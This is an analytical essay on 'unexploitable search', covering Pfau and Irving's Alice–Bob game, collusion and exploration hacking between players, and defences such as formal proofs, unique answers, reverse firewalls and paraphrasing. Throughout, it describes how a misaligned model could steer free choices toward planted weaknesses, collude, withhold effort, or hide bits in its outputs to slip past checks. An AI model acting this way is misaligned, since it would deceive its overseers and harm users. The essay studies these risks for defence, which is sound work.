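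Pfau and Irving state this result for any number of answers, but their notation is easy to misread. They write Bob's classifiers as 1[Y = yᵢ], which equals 1 for one answer and 0 for the rest. If 1 meant "evil", each classifier would flag only one of the four answers, and Bob would win a quarter of rounds if Alice chose uniformly at random. He could triple that by flagging three answers, so this could not be an equilibrium. The 1 must therefore mark the one answer that the classifier does not flag.

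The proof sketch in the paper's footnote fits this reading. Any classifier that can win for Bob spares at least one answer, so the four answers' probabilities of being spared add up to at least 1, and the largest is at least 1/4. Alice can always give the answer most likely to be spared and win at least 1/4 of the time. Bob can hold her to exactly 1/4 only by sparing one answer at a time, each with equal probability.

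With many answers, the game gives Alice very little reason to randomize. The login service has 1,048,576 passing programs, so at equilibrium she wins about one round in a million. If she always takes the three weak options and flips coins for the rest, Bob can spare a program with a sound option, and she never wins. Steering therefore loses her only about one win per million rounds. Pfau and Irving wanted a game in which even approximate equilibria block steering, but here a strategy within a millionth of the equilibrium can steer completely.

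They also acknowledge that this equilibrium is the same as the optimum of maximum-entropy training. The game can improve on an entropy bonus only if developers restrict the players in a useful way.

### From uniform answers to good ones

Pfau and Irving have a "weak goal" of keeping the probability of a bad output no higher than one half. To reach it, they assume that every bad output has a good one close to it that scores about as well, which they call the symmetric solutions assumption. This would be true, for example, if every bad output were a good one with subtle flaws that someone could remove without lowering the score much. They conclude that if Alice plays uniformly, at least half of her outputs are good.

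The conclusion does not follow, because many bad outputs can share one good neighbour. In the login example, fixing the security choices turns any flawed program into a clean one with the same score, so the assumption holds. But each clean program has seven flawed versions: three with one weakness, three with two and one with all three. If Alice chooses uniformly at random, she therefore writes a clean program only one time in eight. With ten independent security choices, the odds fall to about one in a thousand.

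Pfau and Irving leave the definition of "near" open, but a narrower definition does not fix the argument. If neighbours can differ in only one choice, programs with two or three weaknesses have no clean neighbour, so the assumption itself fails.

Pairing each bad output with a different good one would guarantee that at least half the outputs are good. This is possible when the harm depends on a single two-way choice, such as whether reset links expire, but not when a choice has three equally common options and two of them are unsafe.

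Uniform play protects better against a hidden objective that requires all three weaknesses, because only one program in eight has them all.

### Classifiers made from short prompts

Pfau and Irving hope that developers can make the set of classifiers small. They suggest that Bob choose a short prompt, such as "make the reset links expire". A base model then calculates the probability of Alice's answer with and without that prompt, and the classifier flags the answer if the prompt makes it less likely.

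Suppose the base model makes reset links expire in 50% of its login services without the prompt and in 95% with it. If the prompt affects nothing else, it makes a service with expiring links 1.9 times as likely and one with permanent links a tenth as likely, so the classifier flags only the second. Variable names don't affect the classification, because the prompt leaves their probabilities unchanged. Pfau and Irving note that no short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Bob can't waste effort on that kind of variation either.

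Bob can use the same prompt to write his own answer, which makes an unflagged answer easier to find. The players also don't need to talk to each other, so developers avoid the practical difficulties of training models over several turns of conversation.

A prompt's side effects could still make the labels unreliable. Suppose the prompt also raises or lowers the probability of each of a program's 2,000 tokens by a random 5%. The natural logarithm of the program's total probability then shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 2.2. That is nearly as large as the 2.3 difference between a program that becomes a tenth as likely and one that stays equally likely. The classifier would miss about 15% of services with permanent links and wrongly flag about 39% of those with expiring ones. Alice can't tune her wording to exploit these errors, because she doesn't know the prompt,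 but they would slow her training.

Short prompts could make Alice's incentive much stronger. If Bob could only ask about the eight settings of the three security choices, she would win one round in eight at equilibrium. If she always took the weak options, she would lose all of those wins, instead of one in a million.

More generally, Pfau and Irving expect training to converge exponentially faster than with an entropy bonus on tokens if prompts whose length grows only logarithmically with the answer's length can describe every property that matters for safety. This may be because there are far fewer possible prompts than answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 4 × 10^37 prompts of eight tokens, compared with about 10^9,398 texts of 2,000 tokens. They do not prove the claim, and a smaller set of classifiers does not guarantee that training will find the right one.

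The prompts must also be able to distinguish all the harmful outputs. If Bob could ask about only one choice at a time, Alice could always take the weak option on an odd number of the three security choices. Tests of single choices can't detect this rule, as an earlier example showed, but a longer prompt could describe it. Encryption is harder to deal with, because even if Bob guessed a short key and put it in his prompt, the base model probably couldn't apply it when calculating probabilities. Classifiers that ignore variable names also let the names carry a hidden message. Pfau and Irving designed the game to limit hidden objectives, and they set aside the channel version of the problem.

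### Players with limited computing power

Pfau and Irving also hope that a game could work with limited computing power. Choosing uniformly among all top-scoring answers may be too hard for any practical model, but a game could have a useful equilibrium even if both players are too weak to do that. They suggest starting with a Bob whose classifiers are no more complex than circuits of a limited size. A circuit is a network of simple logical operations, and its size measures how much computation it does.

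Alice would then only need answers that such a Bob can't exploit. Cryptographers use a similar idea when they generate pseudorandom bits, which no efficient test can distinguish from truly random ones.

A standard sampling argument shows how much this could help. Let K be the number of Bob's classifiers. Draw k answers from Alice's ideal strategy, and let her choose from this fixed list at random. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a given classifier lowers her winning rate by more than ε below what the ideal strategy would achieve is at most exp(−2kε²). Some list must therefore work against all the classifiers at once if

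K × exp(−2kε²) < 1, or k > ln K / (2ε²).

For the 4 × 10^37 eight-token prompts and ε = 0.01, about 433,000 answers are enough, however many top-scoring answers exist. This shows that a suitable list exists but doesn't give a way to find it. An ε of one percentage point is also small enough only if Alice's winning rate at equilibrium is well above 1%. The 433,000 answers could still share a harmful feature that no eight-token prompt can pick out.

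Pfau and Irving had no theorem for the restricted game. They wrote that they did not know whether it works well with limited computing power and data.

### Classifiers and their opposites

Greenblatt objected that the game could make a harmless model harmful. Suppose developers succeed in focusing Bob's classifiers on harm. A classifier that flags harmful answers has an opposite that flags harmless ones, and a small set of classifiers would probably include both. If Bob can always write an equally good answer of either kind, the results are as follows.

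| | Bob flags harmful answers | Bob flags harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives a harmless answer | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| Alice gives a harmful answer | Bob wins | Alice wins |

If Alice is always harmless, Bob flags harmless answers and wins every round. If she instead gives a harmful answer with probability p, Bob wins with probability p by flagging harmful answers and 1 − p by flagging harmless ones. Alice minimizes the larger of these by choosing p = 1/2. A model that would never have caused harm therefore learns to give harmful answers half the time.

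Greenblatt saw no way to get from a game that encourages harm half the time to one that almost never does, and concluded that "the proposal feels sunk to me". If developers had classifiers that recognised harm, Greenblatt thought, they should reward Alice directly for passing them. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes training of this kind, in which one model learns to detect vulnerabilities and its judgements help train another to write code. The code-writing model then has no reason to write insecure code just to vary its output, but the method works only on flaws that the detector can find.

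An early reply to Greenblatt predicted that harmful answers would be rare among the high-scoring ones. A model that is always harmless would then be close to the equilibrium of the unrestricted game, and one that is always harmful would be far from it. The two models' distributions do differ in this way, but both models can lose equally badly. Suppose ten of a thousand equally good answers are harmful. Bob can win every round against either model: he spares a harmful answer if Alice picks only among the 990 harmless ones, and a harmless answer if she picks only among the ten harmful ones. However, 99% of Bob's best classifiers defeat the harmful Alice completely, compared with 1% for the harmless one, so a Bob who tries classifiers at random would find the harmful Alice's weakness much sooner.

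Greenblatt answered that this reply relied on the maximum-entropy optimum, which restricting the classifiers was supposed to avoid. Pfau agreed that the restriction changes the game significantly, but gave two reasons why the classifiers' opposites might not matter much. The first was that Bob prefers classifiers that make finer distinctions. The second was that an answer that satisfied many harmful descriptions would look bad and lose reward, whereas an answer can satisfy many of their opposites without looking bad.

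Neither reason holds for the login service. If Bob could only ask whether a program has any weakness, Alice would write flawed programs half the time. If he can also spare just one of the eight security settings, he wins more often by doing so, and the share of flawed programs rises to seven in eight. Combining the weaknesses doesn't lower the score either, because a program with all three still passes every test. Pfau's second reason is more plausible for harms that interfere with each other or that a reviewer would notice when they appear together.

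### Three levels of safety

Pfau also argued that how strong the objection is depends on how much safety developers want from the game, and described three possible requirements. The table applies each requirement to a uniform Alice who writes login services.

| Requirement | What Alice must do | What Pfau assumes about the classifiers | Result for login services |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mode collapse | Cover almost all the reasonable answers | It is enough for Alice to satisfy almost every classifier some of the time | Met, since all eight security settings appear |
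| Low correlation | Have difficulty choosing flaws that all serve one hidden objective | It is enough for Alice to spread her answers over all the harmful objectives | Partly met, since each weakness appears in half the services |
| High-stakes safety | Rarely serve any harmful objective | Far more classifiers enforce good behaviour than allow harm | Not met, since seven in eight services have a weakness |

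Pfau doubted that the assumption for high-stakes safety holds when the harms are backdoors in code and the classifiers are prompts. Pfau accepted that this was essentially Greenblatt's point. Pfau expected the two weaker requirements to be easier to meet, because no single answer can satisfy many classifiers at once. For example, a user might ask for improvements to a method of testing AI systems, and each of Bob's prompts might require the answer to draw on a different paper. No sensible answer could draw on all of those papers, so Alice would have to vary her sources.

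Low correlation is the requirement closest to the original problem. Pfau considered two cases, both assuming that most of Bob's possible prompts are unrelated to safety. If Alice is harmless by default, Bob mostly asks for unusual but irrelevant features, which keep her answers varied. If she secretly favours a harmful objective S, Bob chooses classifiers that rule out most of the answers that serve S. Pfau concluded heuristically that Alice can serve any particular S with probability at most v*, the value of the game.

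How reassuring this limit is depends on whose winning rate v* is. If it is Bob's, the limit follows from the rules, provided Bob has a classifier that flags exactly the answers serving S and can write an equally good alternative. Alice wins against that classifier only when her answer does not serve S. At equilibrium, she can't serve S more often than Bob wins, or he would switch to that classifier and win more. But when Bob can spare any one of the eight security settings, his rate is 7/8, so the limit still allows a weakness in seven of eight services.

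If v* is Alice's winning rate, the limit is 1/8, which is much more useful. It holds for an objective that requires one exact setting of all three choices, but not for making reset links permanent, which Alice achieves half the time when she chooses services uniformly at random. The 1/8 limit therefore requires harmful objectives that are narrow and mutually exclusive, which resembles Pfau's condition that Alice can't easily satisfy them together without losing reward.

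Low correlation also depends on Bob seeing everything that Alice sees. If her instructions include the date and his do not, she could choose all the weak options on even days and all the sound ones on odd days. To Bob, each security choice would look like a fair coin flip, but every service written on an even day would have the same three weaknesses. If Bob also knows the date, he can flag weak options on even days and sound ones on odd days.

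### Collusion between the players

Pfau and Irving warn that if Alice and Bob share misaligned goals, they might collude through exploration hacking. In the login example, Bob could never ask about security and flag only variations in the 17 harmless choices. Alice would then randomize those choices while always taking the three weak options.

The scores might not reveal the collusion, because Bob wins more than 99.999% of rounds with or without it. Alice wins one round in 1,048,576 at the honest equilibrium and one in 131,072 if Bob ignores the security choices.

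The zero-sum reward discourages this arrangement, because a Bob who asks about reset links beats this Alice more often. But training can reward that question only if Bob tries it. Jang and colleagues explain that GRPO learns from differences in reward among several attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from the reward when all the attempts are identical. In their experiments, training on ordinary worked examples quickly restored abilities that models had been withholding. Developers could likewise train Bob on examples of security questions, but only about weaknesses they already know about.

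Some evidence suggests that copies of a model can coordinate without exchanging messages. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested thirteen language models in single-round games, telling each only that the other players were running the same model. In two-player games, two leading models consistently did better than the Nash equilibrium, and in several types of game they came close to the best joint result. Coordination was much worse in team games with four or more agents. The players in these experiments could gain from coordinating within the game, whereas Alice and Bob could gain together only by serving a hidden objective outside it. The experiments are therefore evidence about whether Alice and Bob could collude, but they don't test whether the two would try to.

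Using different models for Alice and Bob may help prevent collusion. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired models in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they cooperate than if they both defect. Models with at least 32 billion parameters always cooperated with one another. When one played an 8-billion-parameter model that usually defected, both ended up defecting. A Bob without Alice's training history might disrupt collusion in the same way, but he would also need enough skill to find her habits.

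To check for exploration hacking in adversarial training, UK AISI suggests holding one player fixed and continuing to train the other against it. If the fixed player's reward hardly falls, this is evidence that it was not withholding its best play. In this game, developers could freeze Alice and train a new Bob. Suppose each prompt concerns a single choice, and Alice wins half her rounds because the old Bob asks only about harmless choices. A new Bob who asks about reset links would reduce her winning rate from 50% to zero, which would be easy to see. But if Bob can spare a single program out of a million, her rate starts so low that the fall would be impossible to notice. The check also fails if the new Bob withholds his best play.

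### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

The arguments so far describe what the players do at equilibrium, but training may not get there. *UK AISI's Alignment Team* says that, for the institute's approach in general, developers need some reason to believe that trained models are playing the equilibrium. Standard learning theory provides one only for convex problems, in which improving step by step leads to the best solution, and training a neural network is not a convex problem. According to the agenda, newer theories of learning might help, and developers will probably need to understand some of what happens inside the models.

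Greenblatt's table shows how training can go wrong even in a tiny game. Suppose Alice always gives harmful answers. Bob learns to flag them, so Alice switches to harmless answers, Bob starts flagging those instead, and Alice switches back. Over a long training run, Alice's answers are harmful half the time, the same rate as at equilibrium, but the version that developers release might give harmful answers every time. Developers could reduce this risk by saving many versions of Alice and picking one at random for each request, but they would have to keep all of them in use.

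Some algorithms avoid the problem under suitable conditions. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) reports that self-play can efficiently learn the equilibrium of a related two-player game, in which models compete to give the answer that people prefer. Mathematicians have also proved that, for some algorithms, the final version converges as well as the average over training. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) proves that a KL penalty stabilises learning from a fixed dataset of n examples, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The guarantee requires the data to adequately cover what happens when either player departs from the equilibrium, so a dataset with no questions about reset links might not qualify. Neither result shows that two large language models would converge in Pfau and Irving's game.

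Details of the training method can also remove the learning signal. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) considers a zero-sum game in which one model plays both sides and GRPO scores each of its outputs in both roles. Every reward r comes with a reward of −r for the same output, so the two cancel and the model learns nothing about strategy. Using a separate copy of the model for each side avoids this. Alice and Bob also produce different kinds of output, so developers would have to make an unusual mistake to cause the problem here.

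Alice must also be able to randomize, which current language models do badly when given only a prompt. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models on matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. With equal prizes, it has the same structure as Greenblatt's table. When the models reasoned before answering and had no source of random numbers, they almost always chose the option listed first in the prompt. Google's Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 of its replies in one role. Its choices balanced overall only because Foster had reversed the order of the options in half the prompts. An Alice like this would pass a test that counted weak options across many requests, but a Bob who sees each request could predict her choice every time.

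Asking the models to choose each option with probability one half did not solve the problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna picked the option named in the instruction 84% of the time. When models could see their earlier choices, they often balanced the two options too evenly. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each, so anyone who had seen nine choices could predict the tenth.

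A tool that supplies random numbers reduced GPT-6 Luna's average error across nine target probabilities from 18.65 to 2.69 percentage points, about as low as perfect randomization would give with that many samples. In the more complicated versions of matching pennies, however, some models often did not use the tool, and four of the six models remained exploitable. Foster only prompted the models, whereas the Alice–Bob game would train Alice to vary her answers, which might produce better randomization. If developers gave her a random number tool, they would still need to check that she used it for the choices that matter.

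### The proposed test

Pfau proposes starting with a model trained to imitate vulnerable code and testing whether training on the game can bring the rate of vulnerabilities back to its baseline.

The baseline is a demanding target for this game because the equilibrium can produce fewer clean services than the original model does. Suppose the original model is as careful as the engineer in an earlier example, so that 72.9% of its login services are clean, and training on vulnerable code reduces that to zero. If the game then reaches its equilibrium over the eight security settings, only 12.5% of the services are clean, and the game fails the test even though it worked as designed. A low-correlation requirement needs a separate measurement of how often services written for different customers share the same weakness.

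The test would also need comparisons with other methods. Pfau and Irving ask how the game compares with entropy bonuses at preventing collusion across requests. A KL penalty towards the original model is another natural comparison, since it directly favours a return to the baseline. A model that has only imitated bad code may have learned a habit without a motive, so removing the habit would be weak evidence about whether Alice and Bob would collude.

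*UK AISI's Alignment Team* describes a harder version for alignment methods in general. A red team gives a model misaligned goals, using any training data and methods it likes within a fixed amount of computing. Other researchers then apply the alignment method without knowing what the red team did, and measure how much of the bad behaviour remains. For unexploitable search, UK AISI also suggests a repeated contest in which one side trains a model to evade an inspector and the other keeps improving the inspector.

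As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published results from running Pfau's test on the game. In May 2025, Pfau and Irving said they would soon publish a possible evaluation protocol and datasets, but Pfau's list of posts up to June 2026 includes no such post. In August 2025, UK AISI still listed a red-team protocol for the problem among questions on which it knew of no earlier work. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces the alignment fund's first grants, and none of the three projects it describes in detail concerns the game. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reports that researchers from the institute's alignment team have since founded Sequent with the alignment start-up Timaeus. Sequent is a non-profit that plans to work on several under-resourced approaches to alignment.

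## Removing the free choices

Entropy bonuses, hash constraints and the Alice–Bob game leave a task's free choices to the model and are meant to make it choose at random. Developers can also give the model fewer choices by specifying more of the answer, requiring the answer to take one standard form, or remaking the remaining choices themselves after the model has finished.

### Specifications and proofs

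Adding tests is the simplest way to specify more, but a test covers only the cases it tries. Suppose a login service has a backdoor that opens any account to one secret 40-character password. Random testing would almost never find it. A formal specification instead states the required behaviour mathematically. It could require that, for every account and password, the service admits a user only if the password belongs to the account. The model must supply a proof that its code meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. No valid proof exists for the service with the backdoor, so the checker would reject any proof the model supplied for it.

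The talk *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, which presents a safety method meant for any kind of AI, points out that no procedure can find every hidden flaw in a program, because the general problem is undecidable. A company doesn't need such a procedure if it requires the model to supply a proof of safety with each program. The company then rejects every program without a valid proof, including harmless ones whose proofs the model couldn't find.

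The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI that would use powerful AI systems in this way, according to *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (Baez, 2025). David Dalrymple, whose suggestion led to Pfau and Irving's game, directed the programme until 2026, and Nora Ammann now leads it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the underlying framework, which combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is an explicit mathematical description of the relevant part of the world. It should allow proofs of claims such as "the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%", but it need not predict what will happen.

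In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview from July 2026, Dalrymple compared unsafe AI to uranium, which people can use inside a containment vessel. The AI stays in a sealed computer system and produces a program or an engineering design, and a proof that it meets the specification. Only the result leaves, and only after the proof passes a check.

The programme changed course in November 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the programme stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for this work because general models were likely to gain many of the necessary abilities soon. It put more effort into the mathematical tools and extended them to verifying ordinary software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water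 systems depend on. In the 2026 interview, Dalrymple expected some useful world-modelling tools by the end of 2027.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the properties in the specification. Suppose the company requires proofs that its login service issues a fresh session identifier after each login and that password-reset links expire. That leaves 262,144 of the original 1,048,576 programs, and half of them still leak hints about secret codes through timing. A model choosing at random would then have a one-in-two chance of picking a program with at least one of the three weaknesses, down from seven in eight, but a steering model could still pick one with the timing leak every time.

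The timing leak is hard to rule out because an ordinary specification relates a program's inputs to its outputs and doesn't cover how long the program runs. Specialists can verify timing too, but they need a more detailed model of the machine, and someone has to think to request the check. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the coding agent Kimi-K3 wrote an archive importer that matched its description but let uploaded files determine which program classes were loaded. A formal version of that description would also have allowed this.

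A misaligned model that helps write the specification can also steer the result, by leaving out the property that its outputs would violate. Dalrymple therefore limits the method to uses where people can reliably audit the definition of a hazard. For physical systems, people would also have to audit the world model. Dalrymple expects this to take many thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with help from AI. He thinks it is possible because good scientific theories are short, unlike good engineering designs, which can be too complicated for anyone to follow. People would check the theories and leave the long proofs to a machine.

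That argument is more convincing for power grids than for research advice. Physics gives a compact description of a grid, but there is no comparable theory of which experiment a laboratory should run next.

### Problems with one best answer

Even if a specification excluded every harmful program, a model could still send messages through its choice among the harmless ones. *Unexploitable search* refers readers to a talk by Dalrymple on why Safeguarded AI needs a search that nobody can exploit. In the 2026 interview, Dalrymple gave the example of a superintelligent system that has to design a protective mask with a certain cost, weight and efficiency. Many designs would qualify, and the system could engrave a hidden message on the one it submits.

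Dalrymple's solution is to add criteria that nobody cares about, such as the smoothest shape or the most uniform curvature. The developers rank perhaps 50 of them, and each breaks the ties left by those above it. The system must then prove that exactly one design is best and that it has submitted that design, so it can choose only whether to answer.

Even a simple problem may need a tiebreaker. The number 8,051 has one prime factorization, but a model can write it as 83 × 97 or 97 × 83 and so send one bit of information. A rule that the smaller factor comes first removes that bit.

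For code, the company can define a unique answer by accepting only the shortest program that passes the tests, with ties broken alphabetically. But to prove that a program is the shortest, the model has to rule out every shorter one, which is infeasible for all but very short programs. The company could accept any program within 1% of the shortest, but this would restore the freedom of choice that a model needs to steer the output. A good tiebreaker must therefore make the best answer provable as well as unique.

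Dalrymple guesses that roughly 5% to 12% of GDP comes from tasks for which people could write a specification with a unique solution. Writing those specifications would take a long time. The method still seems technically feasible to Dalrymple, who no longer expects governments and companies to agree to use AI only in this way.

A unique answer prevents steering, but it can still be harmful. For example, the leaky way of comparing secret codes is slightly faster than the safe one. If speed is the highest-ranked tiebreaker that affects this choice, the only acceptable login service has the leak, whoever writes it. Every customer with the same request then gets the same flaw, whereas random choices would have given different customers different weaknesses. The company could rank security above speed, but only for weaknesses it knows about, and it would have to ensure that the model could not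 influence the ranking.

Like Fischer's Oracle, a system that can refuse to answer can send up to one bit through each choice to answer or stay silent. Dalrymple overlooked this when he told The Cognitive Revolution that a system that refuses to answer can't do any harm.

### The danger of choice in encryption

Cryptographers have an exact result about tampered programs that have no free choices. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) considers an attacker who secretly replaces a user's encryption program. The replacement has access to the user's key and also contains a key belonging to the attacker. To avoid detection, it must produce encrypted messages that the receiver's normal program can decrypt. The attacker wants to learn the user's key from those messages.

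Randomness makes this easy because many encryption schemes draw a random string, often 128 bits long, and send it with each message. The tampered program can encrypt the user's key under the attacker's key and send the result in place of the random string. The result looks random to anyone without the attacker's key, and the message decrypts as usual. An attacker who intercepts the message can decrypt the substituted string and learn the user's whole key.

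Another of their attacks works even if the random string is hidden. The program chooses its randomness so that a secret one-bit function of the encrypted message equals the next bit of the user's key. After 128 messages, the attacker has a 128-bit key. Seven bits of randomness per message are enough for the attack to succeed almost every time, and users can't detect the bias even if they know their own keys.

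A language model with access to a programming tool could do something similar. The 17 harmless choices in the login service allow 131,072 versions of any one program. The model could try them at random until a secret one-bit function of the text returned the required value, which would take two tries on average.

Bellare and colleagues call this the danger of choice, and they prove that encryption schemes with unique ciphertexts avoid it. A scheme has unique ciphertexts if, for any given key, message, accompanying data and state of the receiver's program, at most one encrypted text decrypts to that message. The tampered program must send a text that decrypts correctly, and the only such text is the one the honest program would have sent. The attacker therefore can't distinguish the tampered program's messages from honest ones, even with unlimited computing power.

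The receiver's program has to reject every encrypted text except the one the honest program would produce. Making the honest program deterministic, so that it always encrypts the same message the same way, isn't enough. If the receiver's program ignored the last byte of each encrypted text, for example, a tampered program could put any of 256 values there and leak eight bits per message. One option is to replace the random string with a counter, so that the receiver's program can keep its own count and reject any message with the wrong number.

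The theorem has a narrow scope. Bellare and colleagues exclude timing, so a tampered program could still leak the key by delaying some messages slightly. They also consider only the encryption step, and other parts of a communication system may involve random choices too.

The theorem also assumes that the tampered program's messages always decrypt correctly. Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering (2015), in *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance*, object that this assumption severely limits the attacker. Suppose a tampered program works correctly until the user encrypts a particular phrase supplied by the attacker, and then sends the user's key instead of the encrypted message. The receiver sees a single failed decryption and may blame the network. The slack ε in the exploitable search problem creates the same weakness, because a model that is allowed to fail one request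 in a hundred can choose which one.

### Standard forms for code and advice

Bellare and colleagues wrote about encryption, so applying their theorem to AI output is an analogy. The theorem would carry over fully only if a company's checks accepted just one text for each request. Dalrymple's argument about unique answers, by contrast, was about AI.

An ordinary formatting program can remove some of the free choices. It can standardize the spacing, delete the comments, number the variables in order of appearance and sort functions whose order doesn't matter. The company runs the formatter itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the model to follow a style guide. If formatting settles 3,000 of the 3,020 two-way choices in the program from the discussion of hash constraints, the model can send at most 20 bits instead of 3,020.

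Other methods would benefit too. A hash of the formatted program would need about 20 bits instead of thousands. The three security choices would make up 15% of the maximum entropy, up from 0.1%, so a model that always took the weak options would be easier to notice.

Formatting leaves the security choices open because they don't concern how the code is formatted. A formatting program also can't turn all equivalent programs into the same text, since no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. The model can still choose between two algorithms or two libraries. Formatting also makes the code harder for human reviewers to understand, because it removes helpful names and comments. A trusted model could write new ones, though it might get the code's purpose wrong.

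Research advice has no standard form, but a laboratory could replace free text with a questionnaire. Ten questions with three options each would limit the answer to about 15.8 bits. The laboratory would lose any advice that didn't fit the questions, and a misaligned model asked which experiment to run first could still pick the one that serves its hidden objective.

### Remaking choices with outside randomness

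Another approach from cryptography keeps the free choices but takes control of them away from the untrusted machine. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz (2015), in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*, consider a user whose own computer may be compromised. They place a second machine, the reverse firewall, between that computer and the outside world. Unlike an ordinary firewall, which keeps attacks out, it alters the computer's messages so that they can't leak secrets.

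ElGamal encryption, a standard textbook scheme, shows how this can work. To encrypt a message m, Alice's computer picks a random number r and sends the pair

(g^r, m × h^r),

where g and h are public numbers and all calculations take place in a suitable mathematical group. A tampered computer could choose r so that the pair reveals a secret. The firewall draws its own random number s and multiplies the two parts by g^s and h^s, which gives

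(g^(r+s), m × h^(r+s)).

The receiver can still recover m. r + s is uniformly random whatever r was, so the computer's choice of r no longer affects what the firewall sends out. The firewall can do this without access to m or any secret key.

A good reverse firewall must not disrupt an untampered computer, must preserve the security of the original system whatever a tampered computer does, and must stop the tampered computer from leaking information. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz show how to convert any communication protocol into one with the same function and a firewall that prevents leaks to eavesdroppers. They describe their work as complementary to that of Bellare and colleagues, who suppress free choices instead of adding randomness. *Guarding the Signal* (Dodis, Magri and colleagues, 2025) applies reverse firewalls to secure messaging.

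Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz do not treat the firewall as a trusted party. It holds none of Alice's secrets, and the system is secure without it if her computer works correctly. If her computer is compromised, Alice can put several firewalls in a row, and at least one of them must work correctly.

The firewall must also handle messages that an honest computer would never send. An earlier method by Gentry and colleagues could re-randomize an encrypted form of a computation, but only if the sender had built it honestly. Otherwise, an observer could still recognize the result as abnormal, so Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz had to design a new method.

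### Rewriting code and prose

For AI output, the counterpart of a reverse firewall is a trusted program or model that rewrites each answer before anyone uses it. The comparison has some support from alignment researchers. AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a list of open research questions, asks whether anyone can prove limits on the messages a model hides in its text, and whether paraphrasing would provably remove them. The cryptographic theorems don't answer these questions, because a paragraph has no equivalent of the random number r that a rewriter can replace without changing anything else.

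A rewriter can change anything in code that doesn't affect the program's behaviour. For the login service, it could flip a coin for each of the 17 harmless choices after the model had finished, so that those choices carried no information from the model. In an earlier example, a model marked the one valuable service among a hundred by giving a data field an unusual name. Random renaming would erase that mark.

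A rewriter that preserves behaviour would leave two of the three security weaknesses in place, because issuing fresh session identifiers or making links expire would change how the service behaves. It can change the comparison that causes the timing leak, because the safe and leaky versions give the same results. If the rewriter picks one at random with equal probability, a steering model's services have the leak only half the time.

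A behaviour-preserving rewriter can therefore change the weakness that an ordinary specification misses, and the specification can rule out the weaknesses that the rewriter must keep. If the company used both, half of a steering model's services would have none of the three weaknesses. If the rewriter always used the safe comparison, none of the services would have any of these weaknesses.

The randomness must stay hidden from the model until it has submitted its answer. Otherwise the model could predict what the rewriter would do and choose its own options to compensate.

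Prose is harder because the boundary between wording and meaning is less clear. If a model recommends five experiments, a paraphraser can change every sentence and still leave the experiments in their original order. Five items have 120 possible orders, enough to encode almost seven bits. Shuffling the list would remove those bits, but it would also remove information the laboratory needed if it had asked which experiments to run first. Tone raises a similar problem. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model signalled an applicant's nationality by describing the same finances with approval or suspicion. A rewriter that made the tone neutral might have broken that signal, but it would also have removed honest warnings about weak finances.

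A faithful rewriter preserves any harm that lies in the meaning of the text. If a model fails to mention that a control group is contaminated, a faithful paraphrase of its advice will also omit the warning. If it recommends a database with unsafe default passwords, the paraphrase will recommend the same database. A rewriter could substitute a different recommendation of equal quality only if it could judge research plans. If a trusted model had that ability, the laboratory could ask it for advice directly, so rewriting is mainly useful when the trusted model is much weaker than the one it checks.

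Chaining rewriters works less well than chaining firewalls. A corrupt firewall placed after an honest one has little to leak, because it never holds Alice's secrets. But a rewriter reads and edits the program, so a corrupt one could add a weakness after an honest one has finished. A rewriter from the same model family might also undo the protection unintentionally, by choosing the same options as the original model.

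The amount of rewriting needed depends on how well models can hide messages. AISI observes that the strongest known methods for hiding text usually need longer chains of computation than a language model performs internally, so it is unclear whether training could produce them. That limit does not apply to an agent that can run its own code. AISI also notes evidence that models can develop simpler ciphers spontaneously.

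### Proving that a model makes no use of its choices

Developers could leave the free choices alone if they knew that the model was not exploiting them. UK AISI lists as an open question whether anyone can prove that a system makes no "use" of such choices. Outputs alone can't prove this, so a proof would have to be about how the system makes its choices. The encryption attacks by Bellare and colleagues can leak a bit in every message, yet no practical test can tell the resulting outputs from honest ones without the attacker's key. A language model might not hide its messages as well, but a proof would have to rule out the possibility that it does.

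Developers can dictate coin flips to settle the choices they can list, as they could instead of using a hash, and then check that the program follows them. This is similar to the receiver's check of the counter in encryption. It doesn't require understanding the model, but it covers only the listed choices.

For everything else, researchers would need to reason about the neural network itself, and they would first have to define "use". It wouldn't be enough to prove that the output does not depend on some secret input, a common approach in computer security, because a model that always takes the weak option would meet this standard, just as it had a channel capacity of zero. The definition would have to compare the model's choices with a uniformly random choice among all equally good answers, and nobody can list all those answers for a long program.

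Heuristic arguments, which are less strict, may be more realistic. They might assume, for example, that certain facts are independent. UK AISI also asks whether researchers can formalise such arguments so that a machine can check them. UK AISI does not connect this to free choices, but the independence assumption is relevant to them. If a model makes no use of its choices, they are unrelated to any hidden objective.

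A careful model would also fail the test, because it uses its free choices to keep login services secure. Developers would want such a proof only for choices they are content to leave to chance. For the login service, those are the 17 harmless choices, and only after a specification has settled the other three.
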